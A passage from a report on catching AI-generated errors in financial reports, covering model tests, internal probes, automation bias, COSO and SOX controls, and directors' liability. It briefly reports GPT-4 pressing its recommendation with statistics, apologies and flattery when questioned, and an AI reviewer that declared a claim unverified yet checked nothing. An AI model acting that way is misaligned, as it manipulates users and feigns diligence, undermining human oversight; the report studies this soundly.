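The models' arithmetic was mostly correct. Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences with innocent explanations. For Cisco, the model added up cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with the reported total current assets of $35.0 billion. The remaining $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statement left out, so a calculator would not have prevented the false alarm.

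The instructions may have made this worse. They listed simplified sums to check, which a model could easily take to mean that the visible items should add up exactly. Other instructions might produce far fewer false alarms, so Panda doesn't treat the results as a ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also much less impressive than it looks, because the alterations could leave telltale decimals. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, in a statement where every other figure is in whole millions. The model's output sometimes cited the decimals as the reason for flagging a figure. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. That is a good result and better than the conventional program's, although the program's score comes from the unrounded version. But with only 43 correct statements in the test, the real false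 positive rate could be as high as 8%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged all 43, so a company has to repeat its tests before upgrading to a new version of a model.

### Asking how sure the model is

A company can also estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about each figure and have a person check the most doubtful ones. One way is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree, as in Kalai and colleagues' safeguard. This method doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

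*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are in financial calculations. It tested three small open models on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a set of questions that analysts wrote about the filings of S&P 500 companies. Each model answered every question once, then eight more times for each question it got wrong and for a sample of those it got right. When all eight repeats agreed with the first answer, that answer was still wrong in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the model.

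A model's confidence in its own answer is not much help with these cases. Wang showed each model its answer and measured the probability it gave to the word "true". He also looked at the probabilities the model had given to the answer's tokens as it wrote them. He compared such signals by the chance that a wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a right one, which is 50% for random guessing. Among the unanimous answers, the best of these signals reached only 55% to 62%.

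Wang instead looked inside the model. As a model writes, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Wang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers from about two thirds of the way through the network. On the same unanimous answers, the probe reached 70% to 77%.

Some of the probe's score does not come from anything the model has learned. In a pilot, a probe on a network with random, untrained values still scored about 63%, presumably because some kinds of question are harder than others and the probe can recognize them from the wording. The probe's lead was largest for wrong signs and for calculations that used the right numbers in the wrong way, such as dividing an increase by this year's revenue instead of last year's.

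In practice, the gain is useful but limited. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious, they would find 45% of its errors but still miss more than half. They would find 37% if they used the model's assessment of its own answers instead, and 20% if they picked answers at random.

A company can also use the method only on models it runs itself, because providers of commercial chatbots don't normally give customers access to the model's internal activity. The probe also didn't work well on new material. When Wang trained it on either FinQA or TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables in annual reports, and tested it on the other, it usually did worse than the simpler signals.

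All three models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. The marking was also lenient, because any answer within 2% of the right one counted as correct. Revenue of $359 million would have been marked correct if the true figure was $362.4 million.

### Two wrong figures in a report of 200

Error rates from a test can be a misleading guide to how a check will perform on a real report, because tests contain far more errors. Suppose two of the 200 figures in the manufacturer's quarterly report are wrong. If FinGround finds 90.2% of errors, it will flag 1.8 of the two on average.

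The number of false alarms is harder to work out. Guo and colleagues give a false positive rate of 6.1% and a false negative rate of 8.6%, but they don't say what these are percentages of. The false negative rate doesn't match their recall of 90.2%, which means that the system missed 9.8% of the unsupported claims. The 6.1% also appears in their four-week pilot with 24 analysts, as the rate at which analysts corrected the system. That might be a share of all claims, all questions or only the claims the system flagged.

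If 6.1% is the share of correct figures that the system flags, it will flag about 12 of the 198 correct ones. The reviewer will get about 14 alarms, and only one in eight will point to an actual error.

The test results suggest this is too pessimistic. Judging by the rates Guo and colleagues give for different types of claim, 17% to 24% of the claims in their test were unsupported. With that many real errors, a precision of 92.7% implies a false positive rate of only 1.4% to 2.2%. The manufacturer would then get three or four false alarms. The table compares these estimates with the results if both wrong figures are within 5% of the truth.

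| Situation | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, 6.1% false positives | 1.8 | 12 | 13% |
| Ordinary errors, 1.4% to 2.2% false positives | 1.8 | 3 to 4 | 29% to 39% |
| Both errors within 5%, 6.1% false positives | 1.4 | 12 | 11% |
| Both errors within 5%, tighter limits | 1.8 | 29 | 6% |

Most of the alarms are false, even on the most favourable estimate. The test's precision of 92.7% doesn't apply here because about one claim in five was wrong in the test, compared with one figure in 100 in this case.

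The check is still worth running. Looking into 14 figures takes far less time than looking into 200, and the error rate among the 186 unflagged figures is about 0.1%, compared with 1% across all 200. But the manufacturer can't assume the unflagged figures are all correct. If the system's misses are independent, there is a 19% chance that it misses at least one of the two errors. That rises to 49% if both errors are near misses and the limits stay the same.

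Tighter limits make sense for a short press release, where someone can check every alarm. In a long report, they would produce about 29 false alarms for every 200 figures and catch only about a third of an error more on average.

### Errors that pass

A €2.0 million invoice posted twice in Germany would pass all of these checks. The balance sheet would still balance, because the second posting raises both receivables and profit, and a model asked eight times would give the same wrong number each time. Guo and colleagues state that "supported" means consistent with the source, not that the source is correct.

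Software catches some wrong labels. FinGround compares the period and the company as well as the value, and would probably flag nine-month revenue reported as the third quarter's. It is more likely to miss a difference in definition. If a sentence calls 13.8% "the operating margin" and the accounts contain an adjusted operating margin of 13.8%, the value, unit, period and company all match. The only error is the missing word "adjusted", and a program has to recognize that this word changes the meaning while many others don't. Companies can reduce the risk by storing the two measures as separate records and having software insert each label with its number.

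Explanations are the least protected part of a report, since none of FinGround's six types of claim covers causes. At best, the system will label "driven by higher prices in Europe" unverifiable, but it should give the same label to a true explanation that management knows from its own work and never wrote down. Hall and colleagues excluded questions that needed only qualitative interpretation, and Wang used only questions with numerical answers, so their error rates don't apply to explanations. A verification mark beside a growth rate could make the explanation after it more convincing, since, as Solatorio warns, readers may take a verified number as a sign that everything around it is correct.

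## Human review, sign-off and internal control

An automated check can't establish whether higher prices lifted European sales, so somebody has to ask the people who set the prices. Someone also has to take responsibility for the report before the company releases it. Reading the draft carefully isn't enough for either purpose. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, argues that companies designed their reviews to catch human mistakes, such as copying the wrong number, and that reviewers now trust a figure more because a system produced it.

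### Checking one sentence

Suppose the manufacturer's planning team gets this sentence from a model: "Third-quarter revenue rose 4.8% to $362.4 million, driven by higher prices in Europe and an 8% rise in Asia-Pacific sales." A sound review takes six steps.

1. The writer marks the sentence as AI-drafted, so that the people who approve it later know what kind of errors to look for.
2. A reviewer ties out the figures that should appear in the accounts. The $362.4 million agrees with the consolidated accounts in value, unit, period and label. The accounts have no line for Asia-Pacific, so the 8% comes out.
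3. The reviewer recalculates the growth rate from the two revenue figures and gets 5.0%, not 4.8%. The reviewer should choose the two figures independently, because rerunning the model's own calculation would repeat its mistake.
4. The reviewer compares the results with the budget, earlier quarters and the number of orders shipped. This won't catch the 4.8%, but it may reveal an error in the ledger. If German revenue had jumped while shipments stayed flat, somebody might have posted an invoice twice.
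5. The reviewer asks the head of European sales why revenue rose. If the answer is one large order, the sentence about prices is wrong even though every number in it now agrees with the accounts.
6. The team records who checked each figure, which version of the accounts they used, and who approved the text. After a late correction to the accounts, the record makes it easy to find the figures that need checking again.

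Ghani's minimum steps for AI-written reports include marking AI text, verifying sources by hand and testing whether the figures are consistent with each other. He believes the consistency test would have exposed EY Canada's US$200 billion contradiction.

Finance staff describe AI errors in *How to Catch AI Errors Before They Become Business Problems* (2026), from the Association for Financial Professionals, which sells AI training. Anna Tiomina, who runs a finance consultancy, compared a model's summary of a supplier's contract with the original before sending it to the lawyers, and found that the model had added a clause that wasn't in the contract. Another member of the association asked a model to review its own work on a spreadsheet, and it missed its mistake.

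### How much to check for each audience

A company can't review every working note as closely as a securities filing. Few companies publish their review rules, so the following table is a suggestion for the manufacturer, not a description of common practice.

| Document | Figures to trace | Explanations | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft | Main figures and anything odd | Label them as unchecked | The writer |
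| Monthly management report | Every figure behind a decision | Confirm the main ones with their owners | Head of planning |
| Board pack | All | Confirm all with their owners | Chief financial officer |
| Earnings release and script | All, by two people working separately | Confirm all and keep the evidence | Finance chief and lawyers |
| Form 10-Q | All, with evidence for the auditor | Confirm all and keep the evidence | The executives who certify it |

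Text copied from one document to another can miss the review its new audience requires. A paragraph that was good enough for a working draft may end up in the board pack, where readers assume somebody has checked it. The company should therefore keep the AI label and the record of checks with the text, and review the text again whenever it moves to a more demanding audience.

### What a sample can find

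If each of the 200 figures in the manufacturer's quarterly report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. The report therefore has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

A reviewer who is short of time might check 30 of 200 figures at random. If two of the figures are wrong, the chance that both are among the 170 unchecked is 170/200 × 169/199, or 72%. So the reviewer has a 28% chance of finding at least one error, and only a 2% chance of finding both. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to check 155 figures.

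Finding no errors in the sample is also weak evidence that the report is clean. Even if 17 of the 200 figures were wrong, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

Random samples are more useful for measuring how reliable a model is over time. If the manufacturer checks 30 randomly chosen figures in each of 12 monthly reports and all 360 are correct, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.8%, provided that the model and the type of report stay the same. For a single report, it makes more sense to check the figures that matter most and those that models often get wrong, such as comparisons with restated periods.

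All of this assumes that reviewers spot every error they look at. If they spot 80%, even a check of all 200 figures will find both errors only 64% of the time.

### How often people miss errors

Reviewers missed errors long before AI. In the 1990s, the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko asked students to inspect a spreadsheet with planted errors. Students working alone found about 60% of the errors, and groups of three found about 80%.

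Similar experiments with accountants or analysts checking AI-written figures are hard to find, so most recent evidence comes from other professions. The closest is a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a business problem that looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled badly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how to measure the time AI saves, reports the results. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the right answer, in 37.7 minutes on average. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, in 30.9 minutes. A third group had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, and only 60.0% of them got it right, in 26.2 minutes.

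The consultants who used AI were faster and more often wrong, as one would expect if they trusted it too much. But Lijo points out that they may have seen little reason to check, since a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody. The study also doesn't show how many consultants noticed a mistake by GPT-4, because it counted right answers.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than a person's work would get. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, describes two kinds of human error that result. Errors of commission happen when someone follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves the incorrect 4.8% figure. Errors of omission happen when someone overlooks a problem the machine did not flag, such as a missing paragraph about restructuring costs.

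The effect can be large, even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms from 40 cases with a suggested rating from an AI, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of them. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

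Other studies found that experts followed wrong AI advice much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, then could revise it after seeing the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they dropped a correct judgment for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake of their own 29 times. Time pressure didn't change how often they switched to wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results.

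*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. People who are accountable for the result may well check more carefully, although the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

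A financial reviewer can check a draft's revenue figure against the accounts, whereas a radiologist must make a judgment from an image. But reviewers may not make that check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people checking AI-suggested data labels. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

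Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers each saw a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some were told that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. Both groups corrected overly generous grades about equally often, but teachers corrected harsh grades less often when they thought the AI had given them. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. If finance staff behave the same way, a company's keenest AI users may not be its best reviewers.

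Experience in the job itself seems to help, because a low confidence score from accounting software is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to check. Choi and Xie studied software that gives such a score for each transaction it classifies. They analysed data from 79 small and medium-sized companies and surveyed 277 accountants, as CFO Dive reports. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the answer anyway, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*

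In a survey by the careers site Resume Now, 35% of workers said they rarely or only occasionally checked AI output, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey*. The survey covered workers in general, and finance staff may be more careful.

### Making reviewers look

*Trusting the Tool* lists methods that reduce over-reliance on AI, and a promising one is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. A financial reviewer could calculate the growth rate before reading the draft. The head of European sales could explain the quarter's results before seeing the model's explanation, since people may agree with a plausible reason once they have read it.

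Asking the model to explain a figure is riskier than asking it to link to the source in the accounts. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI more, and other research in which they helped only when checking the output was much easier than doing the task alone. A link to the right cell makes checking easier, while a fluent explanation of how the model reached the figure may only make it more convincing.

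Questioning a model's answer in the chat window can also be an unreliable way to check it. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, without changing its conclusion. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

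Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, goes too far in concluding that the whole idea of relying on human oversight "is compromised". Walsh's account gives no figure for how often GPT-4 persuaded a consultant to drop a correct objection, and newer models may respond differently. An accountant can also check an answer against the ledger without having to persuade the model. The researchers also suggest using other AI systems as judges, but most of the models in Panda's test raised far too many false alarms, so a company would have to test such a judge first.

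Highlighting likely errors in AI-generated text may help reviewers catch them. In a field experiment by Accenture and MIT, 140 Accenture research staff each wrote two summaries using text from ChatGPT. One group saw highlights for correct text, possible errors and omissions, another saw them only for possible errors and omissions, and a third saw none (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). Full highlighting helped people find more errors but slowed them down. MIT Sloan reports that highlighting only possible errors and omissions improved scrutiny without adding much time.

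Chakraborty, who was Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gave no detection rates. The highlighting tool was hypothetical, so the result doesn't show how people would handle real software that raises many false alarms. The three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, so reviewers' own sense of improvement is a poor test of training.

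A general warning may have very little effect, at least on AI reviewers. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs that another model had written from SEC filings. Each brief contained nine figures for three companies. The reviewer could look up any line in the companies' statements, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost.

Of the briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model reviewing them the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was only 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the claim unverified and then checked nothing.

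People may respond differently to a warning, but the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. The problem was therefore a failure to check, which a company can fix more easily than poor judgment, by requiring the reviewer to record the source of every figure.

### A policy and a second review that both failed

On April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm apologised to the judge for AI hallucinations in the motion. The errors were in legal citations and quotations, not accounts, but checking a citation is much like tying out a figure, since somebody has to open the source and compare it with the document.

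The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow their firm's rules on generative AI, which look strict. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote in its letter of apology that lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and that it tracked whether they did. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently.

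The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI. That review missed the AI's errors, along with others that people seem to have made by hand. Another law firm in the case, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the problems.

Some of the corrections replaced quotations, and many changed only a page number. A wrong page number is as easy to miss as a growth rate that is off by 0.2 percentage points. 9fin, a financial news service, notes that the corrections cover six filings and that lawyers may cut corners in urgent work. Sullivan & Cromwell maintains that AI caused errors only in the emergency motion.

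The letter doesn't explain why the second review failed. It describes records of who completed the training but mentions no record of who opened which case. Without such a record, a rule that everyone must verify everything is hard to enforce, because the finished document looks the same whether someone checked it carefully or not at all.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Most American companies organise their financial controls around a framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five accounting and finance bodies run jointly. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, keeps the framework's five components and 17 principles and explains what each one requires when a generative AI model does part of the work.

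The first component, the control environment, has five principles. For a drafting tool, they call for a named owner, a policy on acceptable use, trained staff and oversight by the board. Risk assessment has four principles, under which the company considers what could go wrong, including invented content, fraud and vendor changes to the model. The three principles on control activities cover the checks themselves. COSO wants companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence, match the amount of human checking to the risk, and keep the people who configure a tool separate from those who approve its output.

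The three principles for information and communication require the company to keep prompts, sources and model versions and to tell users about known weaknesses. The two principles for monitoring require it to keep testing whether the controls work and to report and fix the failures it finds.

COSO then sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does: extracting data, transforming data, processing and reconciling transactions, running workflows, producing forecasts and insights, monitoring for anomalies, summarising information, and working with people through chat. One tool can belong to several types. For example, a model that reads the manufacturer's accounts and drafts a commentary belongs to at least the three in this table.

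| Type of use | Some of COSO's controls | Some of its suggested metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and insights | Qualified reviewers, citations for all material output, a record of disagreements | Hallucination rate in a sample, share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off |
| Summaries | Human review for strategic or external use, checks that sources are complete and current | Share of claims with citations, share of summaries needing correction |
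| Chat with staff | Verification before output enters official records, logs of prompts and outputs | Data leaks, completion of training |

In one of COSO's examples, a team used an AI assistant to draft quarterly letters to shareholders, and a draft included unpublished internal forecasts. The team then set the assistant to block unpublished figures unless investor relations had validated them. A tie-out would not have caught the forecasts, since they may have matched the company's records.

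The guidance is a useful list of what a company should consider, but it doesn't set acceptable error rates or give evidence of what share of errors the controls catch. Some of the metrics measure activity instead of results. For example, reviewers can sign off on every decision without catching any errors, and Sullivan & Cromwell could have reported excellent training figures.

COSO also recommends separate tests of how well controls and the people who operate them perform. A company could do this by planting wrong figures in a draft, counting how many its reviewers find, and removing the rest before anyone uses the draft. If they find 14 of 20, the company can estimate that its review misses about three errors in ten. Lijo warns that planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, so the share of real errors missed may be higher.

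### Section 404 and the auditor

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management at American listed companies to assess internal control over financial reporting every year. Internal control here means the procedures meant to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls.

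A signature alone is poor evidence that a reviewer did the work. An auditor who tests a review will want to know what the reviewer compared, how large a difference would have prompted questions, and what happened when a difference was that large. The auditor will also ask whether the information the reviewer used was complete and accurate, which is harder to establish if it came from a model.

According to COSO, how much evidence a company needs about an AI model depends on whether management relies on the model. Suppose a model matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after seeing only the model's results. The manager is relying on the model, so the company should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it dealt with exceptions. If the manager repeats the matching for all the entries or a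 sample and documents the result, COSO does not count this as reliance, and the company needs less evidence about the model.

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be enough. The advice serves Deloitte's interests as an auditor, but it is sensible because a company can't recover unsaved prompts at the end of the year.

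A failed review is a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent a material misstatement in the financial statements, or detect it in time. No misstatement needs to have occurred. Suppose a model drafts a manufacturer's note on debt and lists loans due this year among those due later, and the reviewer approves the note after comparing it only with the model's summary. This could be a material weakness, though it may not be if another employee always compares the note with the loan agreements before filing.

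The company can't count on the auditor to catch an AI error, because the auditor is not part of its internal control. If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the company's controls missed, auditing standards treat it as a sign of a material weakness in those controls.

Section 404 does not directly cover the 4.8% growth rate, because the rate appears in the management report and perhaps the earnings release but not in the financial statements. Separate rules on disclosure controls apply to more of what a company tells investors.

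But a management report can become part of the financial controls if the company uses it to find errors in the accounts. In another of COSO's examples, an AI system that estimated unpaid expenses missed a month's cost after a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing. Staff caught the omission when they compared recorded costs with what they expected. If they had let a second model explain the difference, it might have written that costs fell "because of lower usage", and a reviewer could have accepted that explanation.

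Audit regulators have paid particular attention to how auditors use AI. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, named generative AI among its inspection priorities for 2025, according to Trullion, an accounting-software company. Trullion says inspectors will look at how audit firms document and control their use of it. The PCAOB's standards require audit evidence to be reliable and relevant, and an invented summary of a document meets neither requirement. In Britain, the FRC reported in June 2025 that the six largest audit firms were not formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

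Companies should expect auditors to ask similar questions. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Co-Writing End-of-Month Financial Reporting. Here’s What that Means for Auditors* suggests that auditors trace each number back to the underlying data, the logic applied and any changes people made. A company will be able to answer if it kept a record of its tie-out, but may have to repeat the work if it kept only the final document.

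### Whether the time saved covers the checking

Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on professional tasks that take an expert 404 minutes on average. Lijo notes that reviewing the output takes 109 minutes. If an expert reviewed everything, even an instant, error-free model could therefore make the job at most 3.7 times faster. If the expert also has to redo rejected work from scratch, GPT-5 makes the job about 1.1 times faster.

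Accountants may still gain a good deal from the software. PYMNTS reports that users in Choi and Xie's study finished monthly statements within two weeks of month-end, at least a week sooner than non-users, and that quality seemed to improve. But the company that makes the software supplied the data, and the firms that adopted it may already have been better organised.

Lijo proposes comparing the minutes saved on each task with the extra errors that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per report and adds three errors per 100 reports, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) to fix. For the consultants who had GPT-4 and the overview of prompting, the limit was 47 minutes, which Lijo doubts many clients would accept.

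The same approach shows which figures are worth checking. If tracing a figure takes two minutes, checking all 200 in the manufacturer's report takes 6 hours and 40 minutes and finds both errors, which is 200 minutes per error. Checking a random sample of 30 takes an hour but finds only 0.3 errors on average, which is also 200 minutes per error, so random sampling makes the review shorter but no more efficient.

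If software checks the figures first, the reviewer gets about 14 alarms under the less favourable estimate for FinGround, and checking them takes about 15 minutes per real error found. Tracing the other 186 figures as well would take more than six hours and find 0.2 errors on average, or about 32 hours per error. Few companies would do this for a working draft, but correcting a public filing can easily cost more than paying staff for those 32 hours.

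Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should keep looking. In his model, a draft contains at most one important error, and each further minute of checking is less likely to find it than the last. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected trouble later. The best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average time to find one, R is the time needed to fix it, and c is the time lost, in minutes, if it is missed. If q is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes. The table applies the formula to that case and two others, for a model that makes an error in 5% of its drafts.

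| Cost of a missed error | Threshold below which checking doesn't pay | Best checking time per draft | Clean drafts needed to show the model is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | None | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 9 minutes | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | 20 minutes | About 3,600 |

The last column shows how many drafts someone would have to check in full, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below the threshold. At one report a month, the manufacturer would need 29 years to check 352 drafts.

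A better model doesn't necessarily lead to fewer errors in the final report. Suppose a missed error loses the company 10 hours. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a reviewer who follows the formula will cut the checking time from 12 minutes to 9, and the share of drafts that go out with an error will stay at 0.85%. The company gets its reports sooner, but they are no more accurate unless it keeps the checking time the same.

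Trusting the model too much loses more time than it saves. If the reviewer believes that only 0.5% of drafts contain an error when the true share is 5%, the formula recommends no checking. This saves about 9 minutes per draft but adds about 25 minutes of expected work later. The person who saves the 9 minutes is often not the one who bears the consequences of the error. The formula also counts only time, so it leaves out what investors might lose by trading on a wrong figure.

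## When the error is in an internal deck or board paper

Managers and directors use internal papers to decide how to spend the company's money, although investors don't trade on them. A wrong figure can lead the company to set a budget it can't meet, pay too much for a business or build something it doesn't need. No outside analyst or regulator normally checks these papers, so the company has to find the error itself, and it may never do so.

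### From a slide to a warehouse

Suppose nobody removes the invented 8% rise in Asia-Pacific sales from the manufacturer's October management report. The company exports about $40 million of goods a year to the region, and its billing records, which nobody checked, show those sales growing by 3%. The next few documents might read like this.

| Document | What it states | What it agrees with |
|---|---|---|
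| Management report | Asia-Pacific sales rose 8% | Nothing |
| Next year's budget | Asia-Pacific sales will grow 8% | The management report |
| Business case for a $6 million warehouse | Sales will reach $58.8 million in five years | The budget |
| Board paper | Sales will pass the $55 million that justifies the warehouse | The business case |
| Minutes | The board approved the warehouse | The board paper |

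Only the first row has no source. A reviewer who compares each later document with the one before it will find no errors, and a director who has seen the same story in three papers may take that as confirmation. The board paper doesn't show the 8%, only a forecast based on it. At 3% growth, sales would reach only $46.4 million, and the warehouse would fail the company's own test.

A year later, sales are $41.2 million, $2 million below the budgeted $43.2 million. Managers can easily blame a gap of less than 5% on weak demand, so the error may stay hidden, as other errors did in the unverified story about board presentations.

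The manufacturer's other error, growth of 4.8% instead of 5.0%, would do much less damage here because it lowers forecast revenue by less than 1% when compounded over five years. A figure matters more when a small change in it would reverse the decision. The warehouse needs sales to grow by about 6.6% a year to break even, so a director who asked for that rate would know to ask where the 8% came from.

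### A double count worth $100 million

Wrong figures can also distort the price of a whole company. In a 2014 case that did not involve AI, the private equity firm Vista agreed to buy TIBCO, a software company, for $24 a share. TIBCO's adviser, Goldman Sachs, had given Vista a table that counted 4,147,144 shares twice, according to *Delaware Court Refuses to Dismiss Aiding and Abetting Claim* (2016). At $24 each, those shares came to about $100 million.

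Vista had decided how much it could pay in total, then divided that by the number of shares, so the inflated share count lowered the price per share it thought it could afford. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained that both companies believed the deal valued TIBCO at $4.244 billion, when the true figure was $4.144 billion. Goldman's assessment of whether the price was fair used the same spreadsheet, so it couldn't expose the mistake.

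### Management's error or the director's own

An error can reach a director in two ways. In the warehouse example, the error is in management's paper, so every director reads the same wrong forecast. A director's own AI tool can also misrepresent a sound paper. Suppose the paper states that Asia-Pacific sales are growing at 3%, well below the rate the warehouse needs. A director pastes the pack into a chatbot, and the two-page summary mentions "continued growth in Asia-Pacific" but omits the 3% figure and the shortfall.

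When a director uses AI to summarize a board paper, management's review can't catch errors in the summary because management never sees it. The director can check the summary's figures against the paper, but can find an omission only by reading the paper itself. Other directors who have read the paper may correct the mistake at the meeting, but this is less likely if they all use the same summary. Andrew Likierman of London Business School warned Board Intelligence, a board-software company, that directors might then arrive with the same first impression.

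The law also treats the two cases differently, because the rules that let directors rely on others are written for information that someone else gave them.

### Delaware: good faith and reliance

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law sets their directors' duties. These directors must inform themselves before they decide, but a court doesn't hold them liable just because the decision was bad. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* separates the standard of conduct (what the law expects of directors) from the standard of review (the test a court applies if they are sued). The usual test is the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. In a 2026 case, for example, a Delaware court upheld a board's removal of its chief executive because the directors had acted in good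 faith and reached their conclusion rationally.

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors are also "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They can rely on an outside expert too, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest of these conditions.

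A director who relies on the finance chief's paper to approve the warehouse should normally have this protection, even if a model wrote the first draft, because an officer presented the paper. The argument would be much weaker if the director knew that nobody had checked the figures.

A director's private chatbot summary fits the wording badly, because no officer or employee presented it and the chatbot is not a "person" with professional competence. The law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) adds that raw AI output is not naturally a company record, because it comes from outside the controls that make such records reliable. A summary that the company secretary checks and sends out with the pack would be easier to defend, since an employee would have presented it.

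Directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it reports. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) notes that only a sustained or systematic failure shows the lack of good faith required for liability. A single wrong growth rate would fall far short of that standard.

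Akin Gump, a law firm, thinks even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting systems for AI because the technology is new and spreading fast. But a company with an audit committee and a working review of its board papers would seem far from an utter failure. Directors would be much easier to accuse of bad faith if they ignored repeated warnings, such as internal audit findings of the kind in Workiva's survey.

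Officers also have an oversight duty. According to the law firm Fried Frank, they must report red flags to those above them, particularly red flags in their own areas. A finance chief who knows that the drafting tool repeatedly produces made-up regional figures should therefore tell the board.

Delaware companies can also use their charters to protect directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. An honest director who relied too heavily on an AI summary would therefore be unlikely to pay damages at a company with such a charter.

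### Australia: the debt the Centro directors missed

Honest directors have less protection in Australia, where the securities regulator, ASIC, can ask a court to fine or ban them for a lack of care. Its best-known case involved Centro, a shopping-centre group. Centro Properties' 2007 annual report listed about A$1.5 billion of debt due within a year as due later. It also left out about US$1.75 billion of guarantees that the group gave after the balance date. A related company, Centro Retail, misclassified about A$500 million of debt.

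The chief financial officer's team made the classification error, and the auditor, PwC, missed it. The directors missed it too, although they had received other papers showing when the loans fell due. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Justice John Middleton called the directors "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people" but found that all of them had breached their duty of care.

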